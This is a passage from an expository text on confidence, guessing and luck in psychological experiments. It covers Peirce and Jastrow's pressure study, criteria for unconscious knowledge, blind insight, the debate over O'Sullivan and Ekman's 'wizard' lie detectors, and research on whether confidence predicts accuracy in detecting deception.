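The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow ran a classic experiment of this kind on themselves, reported in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). A converted post-office scale pressed on one of the subject's fingertips. An operator either increased the pressure slightly and then reduced it, or did the reverse, following the colours in a shuffled pack of cards. The subject said which change had come first and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he had no preference, so that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

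These are the results for changes of 15, 30 and 60 grams on a load of one kilogram:

| Confidence | Peirce: answers | Peirce: right | Jastrow: answers | Jastrow: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 706 | 62% | 1,123 | 70% |
| 1 | 282 | 82% | 594 | 84% |
| 2 | 102 | 90% | 196 | 94% |
| 3 | 35 | 97% | 62 | 97% |

Peirce was right on 436 of his 706 guesses, where coin tosses would average 353. Fewer than one in a billion sets of 706 tosses would match his score. Jastrow later repeated the task with changes of 5, 10 and 20 grams. He called 93% of his answers guesses and was right on 67% of them.

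Later researchers used the criterion to study learning. In an artificial grammar task, people memorise strings of letters without knowing that hidden rules generated them, then judge whether new strings obey the rules. Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995), in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, found in five experiments that people classified strings well above chance even when they believed they were "literally guessing".

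### The zero-correlation criterion

The zero-correlation criterion uses all the answers. If people beat chance but are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right (an AUROC2 of 0.5), the researcher concludes that their knowledge is unconscious.

The two criteria can give different results for the same data. Peirce's guesses meet the guessing criterion, but his full set of ratings has an AUROC2 of 0.64, so it fails the zero-correlation criterion. Dienes and his co-authors found that people were as confident in wrong answers as in right ones under some conditions but not others. Some researchers treat knowledge as below the threshold of consciousness only if it meets both criteria, as in *Does animacy affect visual statistical learning?* (2023), a study of how people pick up visual patterns.

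The best-known visual experiment of this type is in Kolb and Braun's *Blindsight in normal observers* (1995). Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the visual cortex to discriminate things they say they cannot see. Kolb and Braun tried to produce it in healthy people by hiding a difference in texture with a complementary texture laid over it. In one display, the complementary texture moved in the opposite direction. In another, its lines were at right angles to the original ones, and it was shown to the other eye. People reliably located the hidden difference, but neither their reports nor an objective measure based on confidence showed that they consciously saw it. This was true even when the display lasted one second, although sensitivity to the difference began at about 60 milliseconds.

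The finding is disputed. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* (Rajananda, Zhu and Peters, 2020) lists it among the attempts to avoid response bias that had conceptual or replicability problems.

The criterion also treats the lack of a correlation between confidence and accuracy as a positive finding, but short tests often miss a real correlation. If someone is right 60% of the time and has ideal insight, about three in five 100-trial tests will show no significant correlation.

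### What people mean by "guess"

The main objection to both criteria is that people who say they are guessing may have weak evidence that falls short of their own standard for claiming to know. The objection is old. Blake (2020), in *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness*, credits the psychologist C. W. Eriksen with an influential early critique of the field's heavy reliance on people's reports of their own experience.

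Evidence that varies in strength can by itself produce Peirce's results. Suppose an ideal, unbiased judge matched his overall accuracy of 70% and labelled the 63% of answers with the weakest evidence as guesses. That judge would be right on 62% of the guesses and 84% of the other answers. Peirce was right on 62% of his guesses and 85% of his other answers. The calculation treats all the trials as equally hard, which they were not, but the match is so close that his ratings give no reason to suspect a separate, unconscious source of knowledge.

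Jastrow's ratings show how far a person's standard can move. When he switched to the smaller weights, his judgments became more accurate relative to their difficulty, but his confidence "fell off very greatly". Peirce and Jastrow thought his confidence fell because the feel of a 60-gram change was no longer fresh in his memory. He probably began to call some changes guesses that he would once have rated 1. They also warned that a 0 did not mean the subject had no sensation of preference, only that he noticed none when attending as closely as he conveniently could.

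People may also underreport what they saw when a question takes them by surprise. In studies of inattentional blindness, people busy with one task often say they did not notice an unexpected object. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) reports that such people still answered questions about the object better than chance, including those who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. The study's preferred explanation is that people were at least partly aware of the object but cautious about reporting it.

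### Finer scales and bets

Researchers can reply to the objection by asking about the experience in more detail. People then choose from several levels, such as no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image, instead of only "seen" and "not seen". The lowest level therefore covers a narrower range of evidence. If Peirce had called an answer a guess only when the evidence was within 0.2 standard deviations of the midpoint, graded evidence would predict about 53% accuracy on guesses instead of 62%. A finer scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and a researcher would need roughly 2,000 answers at the lowest level to have a good chance of telling 53% from 50%.

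Another reply is to have people bet on their answers, since anyone with even a faint idea of being right could use it to make money. But people who dislike losses may bet little or nothing on an answer they think has a 60% chance of being right, which would look like a lack of awareness. Dislike of risk can also distort ratings under a quadratic scoring rule.

Rajananda and her co-authors avoided this by making people choose which of two judgments to bet on. On each of 112 trials, 29 online participants saw two faces and judged whether each was happy or fearful. They earned points for correct judgments and for betting on the face they were more likely to get right. They did not know that one face was always neutral. The other showed 5%, 15%, 25% or 75% of a full emotion.

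The neutral face provides the comparison, since nobody can have evidence about an emotion that is not there. If people could identify the other face's emotion without any insight, they would name it correctly more than half the time but bet on it only half the time. Rajananda and colleagues found no sign of this; whenever people could identify the emotion, they also bet on that face more often, as an ideal observer would. How sure people must be before they claim to know does not affect the result, because they only compare one judgment with the other. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024) explains that a habit of choosing the first or second item does not matter either, because the order is random.

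Critics answer that this test can miss unconscious knowledge. Someone might bet on a face because it looked slightly odd, without consciously seeing any fear in it. Michel, in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, calls this mistake the "criterion content fallacy" and argues that if unconscious perception exists, researchers could be routinely underestimating it. *New methods, old questions* (2025) extends the criticism to awareness scales, because a person may have glimpsed something other than the feature the task tests.

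In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge small sideways shifts between lines that were masked or shown for only one to three milliseconds. Using a bias-free test of visibility, they found some signs of perception without awareness but no conclusive evidence.

Baker and Cass (2013), in *A dissociation of performance and awareness during binocular rivalry*, found a gap between accuracy and confidence. They showed a different image to each eye, which makes people see first one image and then the other. Eight observers, including Baker and Cass, each tried to locate 1,440 brief changes in the contrast of one image. When that image was out of awareness, they needed 1.69 times as much contrast to locate a change as when it was visible, and the contrast they needed to feel confident rose by even more. Comparing the two states cancels out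 any fixed standard for saying "confident", but the observers' standard may have changed. They reported throughout which image they could see, and may have been stricter when they knew the relevant one was hidden.

Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) call the scope of unconscious processing "one of the most hotly contested topics in cognitive science". Researchers who only want to separate skill from luck do not need to settle that debate, because a guess based on evidence was not pure luck, whether the evidence was unconscious or merely weak.

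### Blind insight

In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) looked for people whose answers are no better than chance but who are still more confident when they are right, the opposite of blindsight. Standard signal detection theory rules out this pattern because a judge with a d′ of 0 has no evidence on which to base useful confidence ratings.

The data came from 450 students in eight artificial grammar experiments. Each student memorised 15 or 16 strings and then classified 60 or 64 new ones, half of which obeyed the rules. They rated their confidence on a scale from 50 (a guess) to 100.

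Scott and colleagues could not simply pick the students who scored 50% or less and check their confidence on the same answers, because some of these students would have had real knowledge and bad luck. For example, a student with a true accuracy of 60% has about a one in six chance of getting no more than half of 32 strings right. That student's confidence could still reflect real knowledge, and their accuracy would probably return to about 60% on the next set of strings, an effect called regression to the mean.

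They therefore selected students on one part of the test and analysed the rest. Accuracy tends to fall during a grammar test, possibly because the strings that break the rules interfere with memory, so they used the earlier trials for selection rather than a random sample of trials. Selecting on the first half of the test failed, because the 53 selected students had an average d′ of 0.20 on the second half, significantly above chance. Selecting on the first three quarters left 33 students, whose d′ on the last quarter averaged −0.06.

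In that last quarter, these students were right on 50% of the answers they gave with some confidence and on 42% of their guesses. Their type 2 d′, which compares confidence in right and wrong answers, averaged 0.23 (p = 0.028), about the same as for the 165 students who had performed above chance. The apparent insight came entirely from guesses that were worse than chance. Scott and colleagues suggest that the students may have used information that had not influenced their answers to sense some of their errors and lower their confidence.

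They also tested some more mundane explanations. The results don't fit the idea that students pressed the wrong button, noticed, and called the answer a guess. For such guesses to be right only 42% of the time, the intended answers would have had to be right at least 58% of the time, and the confident answers were right only 50% of the time. In simulations, unequal widths of the two evidence curves produced a type 2 d′ as high as 0.23 in only 1% of experiments, and a shifting cut-off completely hid a real d′ in only 0.2%.

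The evidence is still thin. Each student's score depends on 15 or 16 answers, and the 33 students made only about 220 guesses in the last quarter. The whole effect is about 17 fewer correct guesses than coin tossing would produce. The analysis left out more than half of the 450 students, mostly because they had too few answers of some kind to calculate both scores.

The selected students may also have been slightly above chance, since the 95% interval for their average d′ runs up to 0.18. Type 2 d′ is usually about half of d′, so a true d′ of 0.18 would imply a type 2 d′ of about 0.09. The observed 0.23 is only 1.4 standard errors above that.

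Scott and colleagues call for research on other tasks, including perception. A replication would need about 50 students performing at chance to have an 80% probability of detecting an effect of this size. At the original rate of 33 in 450, finding them would require testing nearly 700 participants.

### Confidence that nothing was there

Confidence is usually a worse guide to whether people are right when they say that something is absent than when they say it is present. In *Evidence weightings in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, Mazor, Charles and colleagues showed ten people clouds of moving dots for 0.7 seconds at a time. People judged which of two directions the dots were moving in during some blocks, and whether the dots were moving together at all during others. The analysis covered 1,800 trials per person, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep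 accuracy at around 70% in both tasks.

In the second task, AUROC2 was 0.11 higher for "yes" answers than for "no" answers. People were also slower and less confident when they answered "no". The researchers found no such differences between the two answers when people judged direction.

Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020) found the same pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*. They tested 35 people on faint striped patches. Accuracy was 75% when people judged whether a patch was there and 76% when they judged its tilt. People gave the highest of six confidence ratings to 46% of their "yes" answers but only 26% of their "no" answers. Confidence ratings separated right from wrong less well for "no" answers than for tilt judgments. They were not significantly better at this for "yes" answers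 than for tilt judgments.

Unequal widths of the two evidence curves can produce the same gap even without poor insight. Take a judge with 74% accuracy who says "yes" half the time and rates confidence by distance from the criterion. If the signal curve is a quarter wider than the noise curve, AUROC2 will be about 0.76 for "yes" answers and 0.64 for "no" answers. This 0.12 gap is almost the same as the one in the moving-dots experiment.

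How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can also depend on why people miss something. In *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues, 2020), 35 students looked for animals in rapid streams of pictures. Some animals were hard to see because the researchers had scrambled the image. Others were clear but came a quarter of a second after another target, when attention often lapses. Accuracy was about 70% in both cases. Confidence in "no" answers separated right from wrong better when attention was the problem than when the image was scrambled, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). Confidence in "yes" answers was about equally informative in both cases. Kellij and colleagues attribute the result to a wider signal curve for the scrambled images.

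Researchers should score "yes" and "no" answers separately, because combining them may make someone who says "no" more often seem to have less insight. They should also be careful about treating an unsure "no" as luck and a confident "no" as skill. A person who sees nothing and always says "no" will be right on every trial without a signal, however confident they feel. The same problem could affect lie detection if "truth" means only that the judge noticed no sign of a lie.

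### What a "guess" can reveal about luck

Peirce got 436 of his 706 guesses right. Under the correction for guessing, he knew about 166 of those answers and got the other 270 by luck. If evidence comes in degrees, no real line divides the two groups. On either view, counting all 436 as luck would badly understate his skill.

Researchers can establish this much because they control the stimulus. They can repeat the same small difference hundreds of times to measure precisely how accurate guesses are. They can also vary the size of the difference. Peirce and Jastrow found that answers with the same confidence rating were right more often when the difference in pressure was larger, so the pressure must have affected the answers in ways the ratings did not capture. Researchers can also remove the signal, as with the neutral faces, to see how people answer and bet when they have no evidence. Experiments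 on lie detection have no equivalent, because lies do not come in measured strengths.

Even with this much control, a researcher still cannot tell which individual guesses were lucky.

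## Screening for people who are unusually good at spotting lies

If 12,000 people toss a coin for every answer on a ten-clip lie-detection test, about 12 of them will get all ten right. A search for talented judges will therefore select lucky people along with skilled ones, and the highest scores produced by luck get higher as more people are tested. Psychologists have argued since 2007 about whether the best-known search of this kind found experts or lucky guessers.

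### The 29 wizards

In 2004, the psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported that they had found 29 exceptional lie detectors, whom they called wizards, among more than 12,000 professionals. *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*, Payne's newspaper report on the project, describes how volunteers such as lawyers, police officers and therapists watched up to three sets of ten video clips. People talked about their opinions in one set, whether they had stolen $50 in another, and their feelings in the third. To count as a wizard, a volunteer had to get at least nine clips right on the opinion test and at least eight on either the crime test or the emotion test.

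A high score on one ten-clip test is weak evidence of talent. Paul Ekman Group's *Wizards of Lie Detection* describes a test with five liars among ten speakers, and reports that only about 5% of the tens of thousands of people who saw it did better than chance. If that means getting at least eight right, coin tossing would produce about the same result, because 5.5% of coin tossers would score that high.

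Passing two tests is much harder. In 2007, Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal calculated how many people would manage it by luck. If x is the probability of passing the opinion test, y the crime test and z the emotion test, the probability of qualifying is

p = x(y + z − yz)

The part in brackets is the probability of passing at least one of the last two tests. For a coin tosser, x is 11/1,024, or 1.07%, and y and z are both 56/1,024, or 5.47%, so p is 0.114%. Bond and Uysal put the expected number of lucky wizards at about 15, and the exact figure for 12,000 people is 13.7.

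The 29 wizards are about twice as many as that, and 12,000 coin tossers would produce 29 or more only about once in 5,000 tries. But coin tossing is the wrong comparison if ordinary judges do slightly better than chance. When Bond and Uysal used the accuracy that students had actually achieved on these tests, the expected number rose to about 70. A small advantage on each clip has a large effect on the number of very high scores:

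| Assumed accuracy | Expected wizards if 12,000 people take all three tests | Test-takers needed for luck to produce 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin tossing) | 14 | 25,400 |
| 54% (the average in the field) | 41 | 8,500 |
| That of earlier student judges | about 70 | about 5,000 |
| That of all earlier judges | about 155 | 2,248 |

In every row except the first, luck would produce more than 29 wizards if everyone had taken all three tests. Bond and Uysal concluded that chance could explain the wizards, but they acknowledged that real ones might still be found.

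### How many people took all three tests

The weak point in this calculation is the number of people who took all three tests, which Bond and Uysal did not know. O'Sullivan and Ekman had tested over 12,000 people, but used the first result to decide whom to invite to the later tests. If only 1,000 people had taken all three, and they were as accurate as the students, luck would have produced about six wizards, so 29 would be strong evidence of skill.

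Bond and Uysal offered a second calculation, which they considered easier to defend. It leaves out the opinion test, because everyone invited to continue had already passed it, and estimates how many of those people would pass at least one of the other two tests by luck. At the students' level of accuracy, about 25% would, so luck would produce 29 wizards from 114 people who continued.

About 276 of the 12,000 would be expected to pass the opinion test at that level of accuracy. If all of them had continued, luck would have produced the 70 wizards in the table, more than the 29 identified. If only 60 had continued, luck would have produced about 15, and 29 would be hard to explain without skill. The original report omits how many continued, so it is unclear whether 29 is more or fewer than luck would have produced.

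O'Sullivan replied in 2007 that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented how she and Ekman chose their experts, ignored one class of them, and confused a theoretical use of the binomial distribution with an empirical use of the normal one. She argued that the experts stood out when compared with the scores people actually got, and later described them as at least two standard deviations above the average. This does not rule out luck, because on a ten-clip test the scores of equally skilled judges have a standard deviation of about 16 points from luck alone. Among 12,000 such judges, hundreds will score two standard deviations above the average on any one test.

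O'Sullivan also reported finding no experts among college students, although researchers had examined thousands. If wizards were only lucky, they should turn up at similar rates in groups of similar average accuracy. But this argument depends on the same missing number. If 2,000 students with an accuracy of 54% had taken the opinion test, and everyone who passed had taken the other two, about seven would have qualified by luck. Finding none suggests that few students took the later tests.

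The best evidence for skill in the screening data comes from the newspaper report. By then the project had found 31 wizards among more than 13,000 people, and according to Payne, 14 of them had passed all three tests. If the wizards had only the students' level of accuracy and had qualified by luck, no more than about 7% of them, or about two of the 31, should have passed both the crime test and the emotion test. This comparison does not depend on how many people took part. If people who passed both of those tests needed only eight right on the opinion test, luck could account for about eight of the 31, but it would still produce 14 or more only about 1% of the time.

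I would be a mistake to treat this as settled, though.

The count comes from a newspaper, and Bond and Uysal noted that people were invited to the later tests based on their own reports of their first score. Someone who misreported that score might also have misreported others or already seen some of the clips. Supervised tests with new senders would remove these doubts.

### Removing luck from the spread of scores

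Another way to look for talent is to ask how much all judges differ once luck is taken away. Suppose judges with an average accuracy of 54% each rate 20 clips, and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Because the variances of skill and luck add up,

true variance = observed variance − P(1 − P)/n

where P is average accuracy and n is the number of clips. Luck contributes 0.54 × 0.46 / 20, which is a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Subtracting 11.1² from 12² leaves 19.8, so the judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points.

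Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo applied this idea to 247 samples of judges in 2008. Their samples had taken tests of different lengths, which allowed them to estimate the effect of luck from the data. They fitted a line of the form

observed standard deviation = a + b/√n

As n grows, b/√n shrinks towards zero, so a is the spread that would remain on an infinitely long test. For judges' ability, a was less than one percentage point.

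Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, used the fitted line to predict the spread in their own experiments as 14 points for a 12-clip test and 11.57 points for an 18-clip test. The line through those two values is roughly 0.8 + 46/√n, where n is the number of clips, so nearly all of the predicted spread comes from luck.

If judges' true accuracy averages 54% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a judge who is better than 97% of others would have a true accuracy of only about 56%. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual scores in the analysis, about 75%, were no higher than guessing would have produced.

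Law and colleagues' second experiment shows an advantage of the line over simple subtraction. In it, 117 German speakers judged 18 clips in their own language and averaged 55.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. The subtraction formula gives a spread from luck of 11.7 points, more than the whole observed spread. This estimate is too high because the formula treats all clips as equally hard. Some senders fooled most judges and others fooled hardly anyone, and luck affects scores less when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Allowing for these differences lowers the spread from luck to about 10.4 points and leaves about two points for skill, too little to distinguish from zero.

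### Differences between senders

Senders differed far more than judges did. In the same experiment, the share of judges who were right about a sender ranged from 18% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 23.4 points. Luck accounts for very little of this variation, because each percentage is based on 117 judges.

Law and colleagues also measured consistency with coefficient alpha, which is near 0 when scores on different parts of a test are unrelated and near 1 when they agree closely. Alpha was 0.03 for judges' accuracy and 0.97 for how easily senders could be detected. The comparison is a little unfair because each judge gave 18 answers while each sender received 117. If each sender had received only 18, alpha would be about 0.83 by the standard formula for changing a test's length, still far above 0.03.

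Bond and DePaulo had found the same order across earlier research. Law and colleagues give Bond and DePaulo's estimates of alpha as 0.13 for judges' accuracy, 0.43 for their tendency to believe people, 0.67 for how easily senders could be detected and 0.75 for how credible senders seemed. Judges who did well on lies did no better on truths, with a correlation of −0.09. A general talent for spotting lies should raise both scores, whereas a tendency to answer "truth" raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies.

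A sender's credibility is the share of judges who believe that person, whether or not the statement is true. According to Science News, judges believed liars who seemed highly credible more often than honest people who did not. Law and colleagues suggest that some high scores in earlier studies came from tests with senders who were easy to detect.

### Could the average hide a few experts?

A small standard deviation in true accuracy does not rule out rare experts. If one judge in 1,000 had a true accuracy of 84% and everyone else had 54%, the standard deviation would be only 0.95 points. That fits Bond and DePaulo's estimate, yet a group of 12,000 professionals would include about 12 experts. Their analysis is strong evidence against large differences among ordinary judges, but much weaker evidence against the existence of a few experts.

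O'Sullivan's main objection was that many of the studies used students as judges and tested them on trivial lies. She told Science News that people do differ in this ability "if you pick your subjects appropriately". She and Ekman believed that experience helps with particular kinds of lies, and that some therapists are therefore good at spotting false feelings and some police officers at spotting lies about crimes.

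Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, replied to O'Sullivan and to a separate critique of their statistics by Pigott and Wu. Bond and DePaulo's data were already relevant to O'Sullivan's objection. A substantial minority of the studies had tested people with professional experience of lies, and Science News reports that these judges did no better than inexperienced ones. Judges were also no more accurate with highly motivated liars, such as crime suspects, than with students pretending to have stolen money.

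O'Sullivan and her colleagues answered with a review limited to police officers. *Police lie detection accuracy* (2009) covered 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries and found that officers were significantly more accurate when the liar had a lot to gain or lose. This supports the complaint about trivial lies, but it does not show that some officers are wizards, because the higher group average may only mean that high-stakes lies are easier for everyone to spot.

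Other critics object to the design of the tests. Wright et al. accept that existing research shows no stable differences between judges, but argue that this holds only for the kinds of experiment used so far. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports a similar argument from Levine's team. Judges in most experiments watch passively for signs of lying, while real interrogators can ask strategic questions. Some people may be much better than others at asking such questions, and a test made of video clips would not measure that skill.

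Judges may also differ more when the material contains usable clues. In an experiment in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, people played a game in which an improbable result was a sign of a lie. Players caught 36% of about 15 lies and wrongly suspected 15% of the truthful reports. Their mean d′ was 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.58. With so few lies, luck would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 among equally skilled players, so real differences in skill would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 as well. Players whose suspicions followed the improbable results more closely had a higher d′. Part of that link may be luck, because both measures come from the same answers. A player whose guesses happened to land on lies would also seem to be using the clues.

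### Testing the high scorers again

Retesting the wizards with new senders resolves most of the uncertainty about whether they are skilled or lucky. Lucky judges should fall back towards the average, while skilled ones should stay near the top. Earlier research found a reliability of 0.13 for judges' accuracy. At that level, someone who scores 90% on the first test should average about 59% on a similar second test.

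Suppose 12,000 people include 12 experts with a true accuracy of 85%, and everyone else has 54%. All of them follow the wizard procedure, and those who qualify then judge 20 new clips:

| | Ordinary judges | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 11,988 | 12 |
| Expected to qualify as wizards | 41 | 6 |
| Expected to then get at least 16 of 20 right | 0.6 | 5 |

After screening, only about one wizard in eight is an expert. After the retest, almost nine in ten are.

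The psychologist Gary Bond ran a retest of this kind in 2008. He showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by people on parole, then retested the most accurate judges. He identified two experts, both Native American women who worked as correctional officers for the US Bureau of Indian Affairs. They scored over 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second, with a high d′ and no response bias. Eye tracking indicated that they decided quickly and relied on nonverbal cues.

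This is better evidence than a high score from a single round of screening. On a 20-clip test, a judge with a true accuracy of 54% would get 18 or more right about once in 1,400 attempts, so two such scores from a small retested group would be very unlikely without skill. But the evidence comes from two people, and the speakers were all parolees. Correctional officers might have learned to read parolees without being able to spot lies in general.

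Retests of ordinary judges have given mixed results. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students took two tests a week apart. Their scores were highly reliable when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but not significantly correlated when they watched adults give true or invented accounts. The students found all the lies hard to detect, so even the reliable scores do not show high ability. The results suggest that judges can differ consistently on one kind of lie and not on another.

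Law and colleagues did not retest high scorers, but they checked whether judges were consistent from clip to clip. Their first experiment removed the meaning of the words, partly because earlier research had found that people with aphasia, whose language processing is impaired, were better than others at detecting lies. They analysed answers from 123 English-speaking students who judged 12 recordings in German. Accuracy averaged 45.4%, significantly below chance, and alpha, which measured consistency across clips, was 0.15. Accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths were weakly positively correlated (0.18, p = 0.045). In the second experiment, with German-speaking judges, the correlation was −0.14 and not significant, so the earlier result may have been luck.

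Testing many traits on one group can produce a false explanation of talent by luck, just as testing many people can produce lucky wizards. In the first experiment, Law and colleagues compared lie-detection scores with a large set of tests of intelligence, hearing, personality and emotional skill. One test of recognising emotions in faces had a correlation of −0.19 with accuracy, with a p-value of 0.03, but the p-value rose to 0.97 after they corrected for the number of correlations they had examined.

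### What a fair test would need

In a fair test of the wizards, researchers would start by recording how many people took each test and how many dropped out. They would set the pass mark in advance, supervise the scoring, and use senders whom the judges had never seen. They would also use equal numbers of lies and truths, so that a judge with a stable truth bias would not appear skilled because of it.

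The retest would also have to be long enough to separate experts from lucky judges. If 29 people each judged 40 new clips and the pass mark were 32, an ordinary judge with 54% accuracy would pass about once in 1,700 attempts. There would be less than a 2% chance that any of 29 ordinary judges would pass, while an expert with 85% accuracy would pass 86% of the time. Further tests with different kinds of lies could then show whether the skill is general.

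A retest would check high scorers more directly than confidence ratings, because the dispute is over whether their high accuracy continues. Ratings can miss skill when a judge has equally good evidence on every clip, and high scorers make too few mistakes for a reliable AUROC2.

O'Sullivan and Ekman's rule counted only correct answers, and Gary Bond also identified his experts by accuracy. Confidence ratings might still be useful in such a search. Kenrick's (2023) thesis on expertise and deception describes a framework in which experts in any field perform consistently across time and situations and judge their own performance accurately. A retest checks consistency, but researchers would need a confidence rating for each clip to check self-judgment and to learn which of an expert's answers deserve the most trust.

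## Lie-detection experiments that recorded confidence

Ordinary people have very little skill at detecting lies, so there is little skill for confidence ratings to reveal. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe people.

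Average accuracy varied little from one experiment to another. Of 292 groups of judges who answered "lie" or "truth", the best got 73% right, but fewer than one in seven got more than 60%. Judges averaged 54.0% when they could see and hear the sender and 50.5% when they watched silent video. In experiments that varied whether judges had seen the sender before, earlier exposure raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%. The mean d′ was 0.24.

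Under the correction for guessing, the average judge knows about eight answers in every 100. Confidence ratings would be very useful if they could identify those answers.

### Confident judges and confident answers

Researchers long thought that judges' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy in detecting lies. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 independent samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between accuracy and confidence, not significantly different from zero.

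That correlation could be low even if confidence ratings were informative. Whether more confident judges are better than less confident ones is a separate matter from whether a judge's more confident answers are better than the same judge's less confident ones. Here are four invented judges who each rate 100 clips:

| Judge | Average confidence | Right among the surer 50 | Right among the less sure 50 | Overall accuracy |
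|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 30 | 24 | 54% |
| D | 60% | 30 | 24 | 54% |
| E | 80% | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| F | 60% | 24 | 24 | 48% |

Judges C and D are both right more often when they feel surer. A researcher who compared only their averages would miss this and conclude that confidence is useless, because C is much more confident than D but no more accurate. By contrast, judge E is more confident and more accurate than judge F, but neither judge's ratings help to separate that judge's right answers from the wrong ones.

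Separating skilled answers from lucky ones requires comparing each judge's own answers, whereas deciding which judge to believe requires comparing judges with one another. Smith and Leach (2019), in *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*, argued that earlier research had only compared judges with one another, because it correlated each judge's average confidence with the proportion of lies that judge had caught.

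The comparison between judges was also bound to give a small number. As the search for expert lie detectors suggested, judges' true accuracy probably has a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. If each judge rates 16 clips, luck adds a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. The largest correlation that average confidence could then have with observed accuracy, even if it matched true ability perfectly, is

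1 / √(1² + 12.5²) = 0.08

The 0.04 that DePaulo and colleagues found is half of this maximum. It is weak evidence that people misjudge their own ability, because they hardly differ in ability.

People judging whether others are lying differ a great deal in confidence. In *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023) analysed more than 45,000 judgments and estimated that differences between judges explained 46% of the variation in confidence but less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. Some judges were consistently more confident than others but were no more accurate.

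### The confidence–accuracy characteristic

Smith and Leach compared answers instead of judges, using a method from eyewitness research called confidence–accuracy characteristic analysis. When a witness picks a suspect out of a line-up, the police want to know how far to trust that identification, given how sure the witness was. Researchers can study this by showing people a staged crime, so that they know who the culprit is. They then group the identifications by confidence and plot the share that were correct at each level.

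The relationship between confidence and accuracy can be strong for memory of faces. In *Child witness expressions of certainty are informative*, 2,205 children watched a video of a person and then tried to identify that person in a line-up. Confidence was strongly related to accuracy from age 10, and the relationship began to emerge at about seven. The study explains this with a signal detection model.

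For lie detection, a researcher can take all the "lie" answers given at one level of confidence and calculate

accuracy = lies called lies / (lies called lies + truths called lies)

Suppose judges see 1,000 lies and 1,000 truths, and answer "lie" for 470 of the lies and 390 of the truths. If they are highly confident in 120 of the 470 correct answers and 90 of the 390 wrong ones, then 57% of the high-confidence "lie" answers are right, compared with 54% of the low-confidence ones. The researcher repeats the calculation for "truth" answers. The result looks like a calibration curve, but the ratings don't have to be probabilities, and a scale from "guessing" to "certain" works just as well.

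Smith and Leach based their prediction on signal detection theory, which implies that more confident answers should be right more often if people can tell lies from truths at all. They reported that high-confidence decisions were more accurate than low-confidence ones. They accepted that the older view had made sense when people seemed to have little ability to detect lies, but argued that researchers now agree that people can detect them under certain conditions.

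### Twelve studies that found nothing

Three years later, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *The confidence-accuracy relation*. They re-analysed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants, using the various measures that earlier researchers had chosen, often without explaining why. The measures sometimes gave different results, which Volz and colleagues attributed to conceptual differences between the measures. But none of the 12 studies showed a relationship between confidence and accuracy on any measure.

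An unsuitable measure therefore can't be the whole reason that researchers fail to find one. A more likely reason is that the judges had almost no skill. In the 2023 paper by the same three psychologists, judges were right 51% of the time. Young (2023) describes the paper's design in *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* Eighty students and staff at Miami University each recorded four statements about people they liked or disliked, two true and two false. Almost 3,000 judges each saw 16 of these statements, answered "lie" or "truth" and rated their confidence.

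The two papers probably share most or all of their data. If 2,817 people gave 16 answers each, they would have made 45,072 judgments, which fits both "almost 3,000" judges and "more than 45,000" judgments. If so, the papers are not independent evidence, and the people in the 12 studies that found nothing were practically guessing.

### How big a difference to expect

Theory gives a way to check whether the two sides really disagree. An ideal, unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.2 is right 54% of the time. If a researcher divides this judge's answers into a surer half and a less sure half, the surer half will be right 56% of the time and the other half 52%. The same calculation for other levels of skill gives these results:

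| d′ | Overall accuracy | Surer half | Less sure half | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 51.6% | 50.4% | 56,000 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 65.6% | 54.2% | 570 |
| 1 | 69% | 79.3% | 59.0% | 150 |

The last column is the approximate number of judgments needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the halves in a two-sided test at the 5% level. It is higher than the 1,900 clips calculated earlier for AUROC2 at 54% accuracy because that calculation was for a one-sided test with finely graded ratings, and sorting the ratings into two halves loses some of their information.

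At 54% accuracy, a typical study with about 650 judgments would have had only about a 22% chance of detecting the difference, even if every judge had ideal insight. The largest study in Bond and DePaulo's review collected 10,304 judgments, 64 from each of 161 judges, who were 54.3% accurate. A study of that size could easily have detected the difference.

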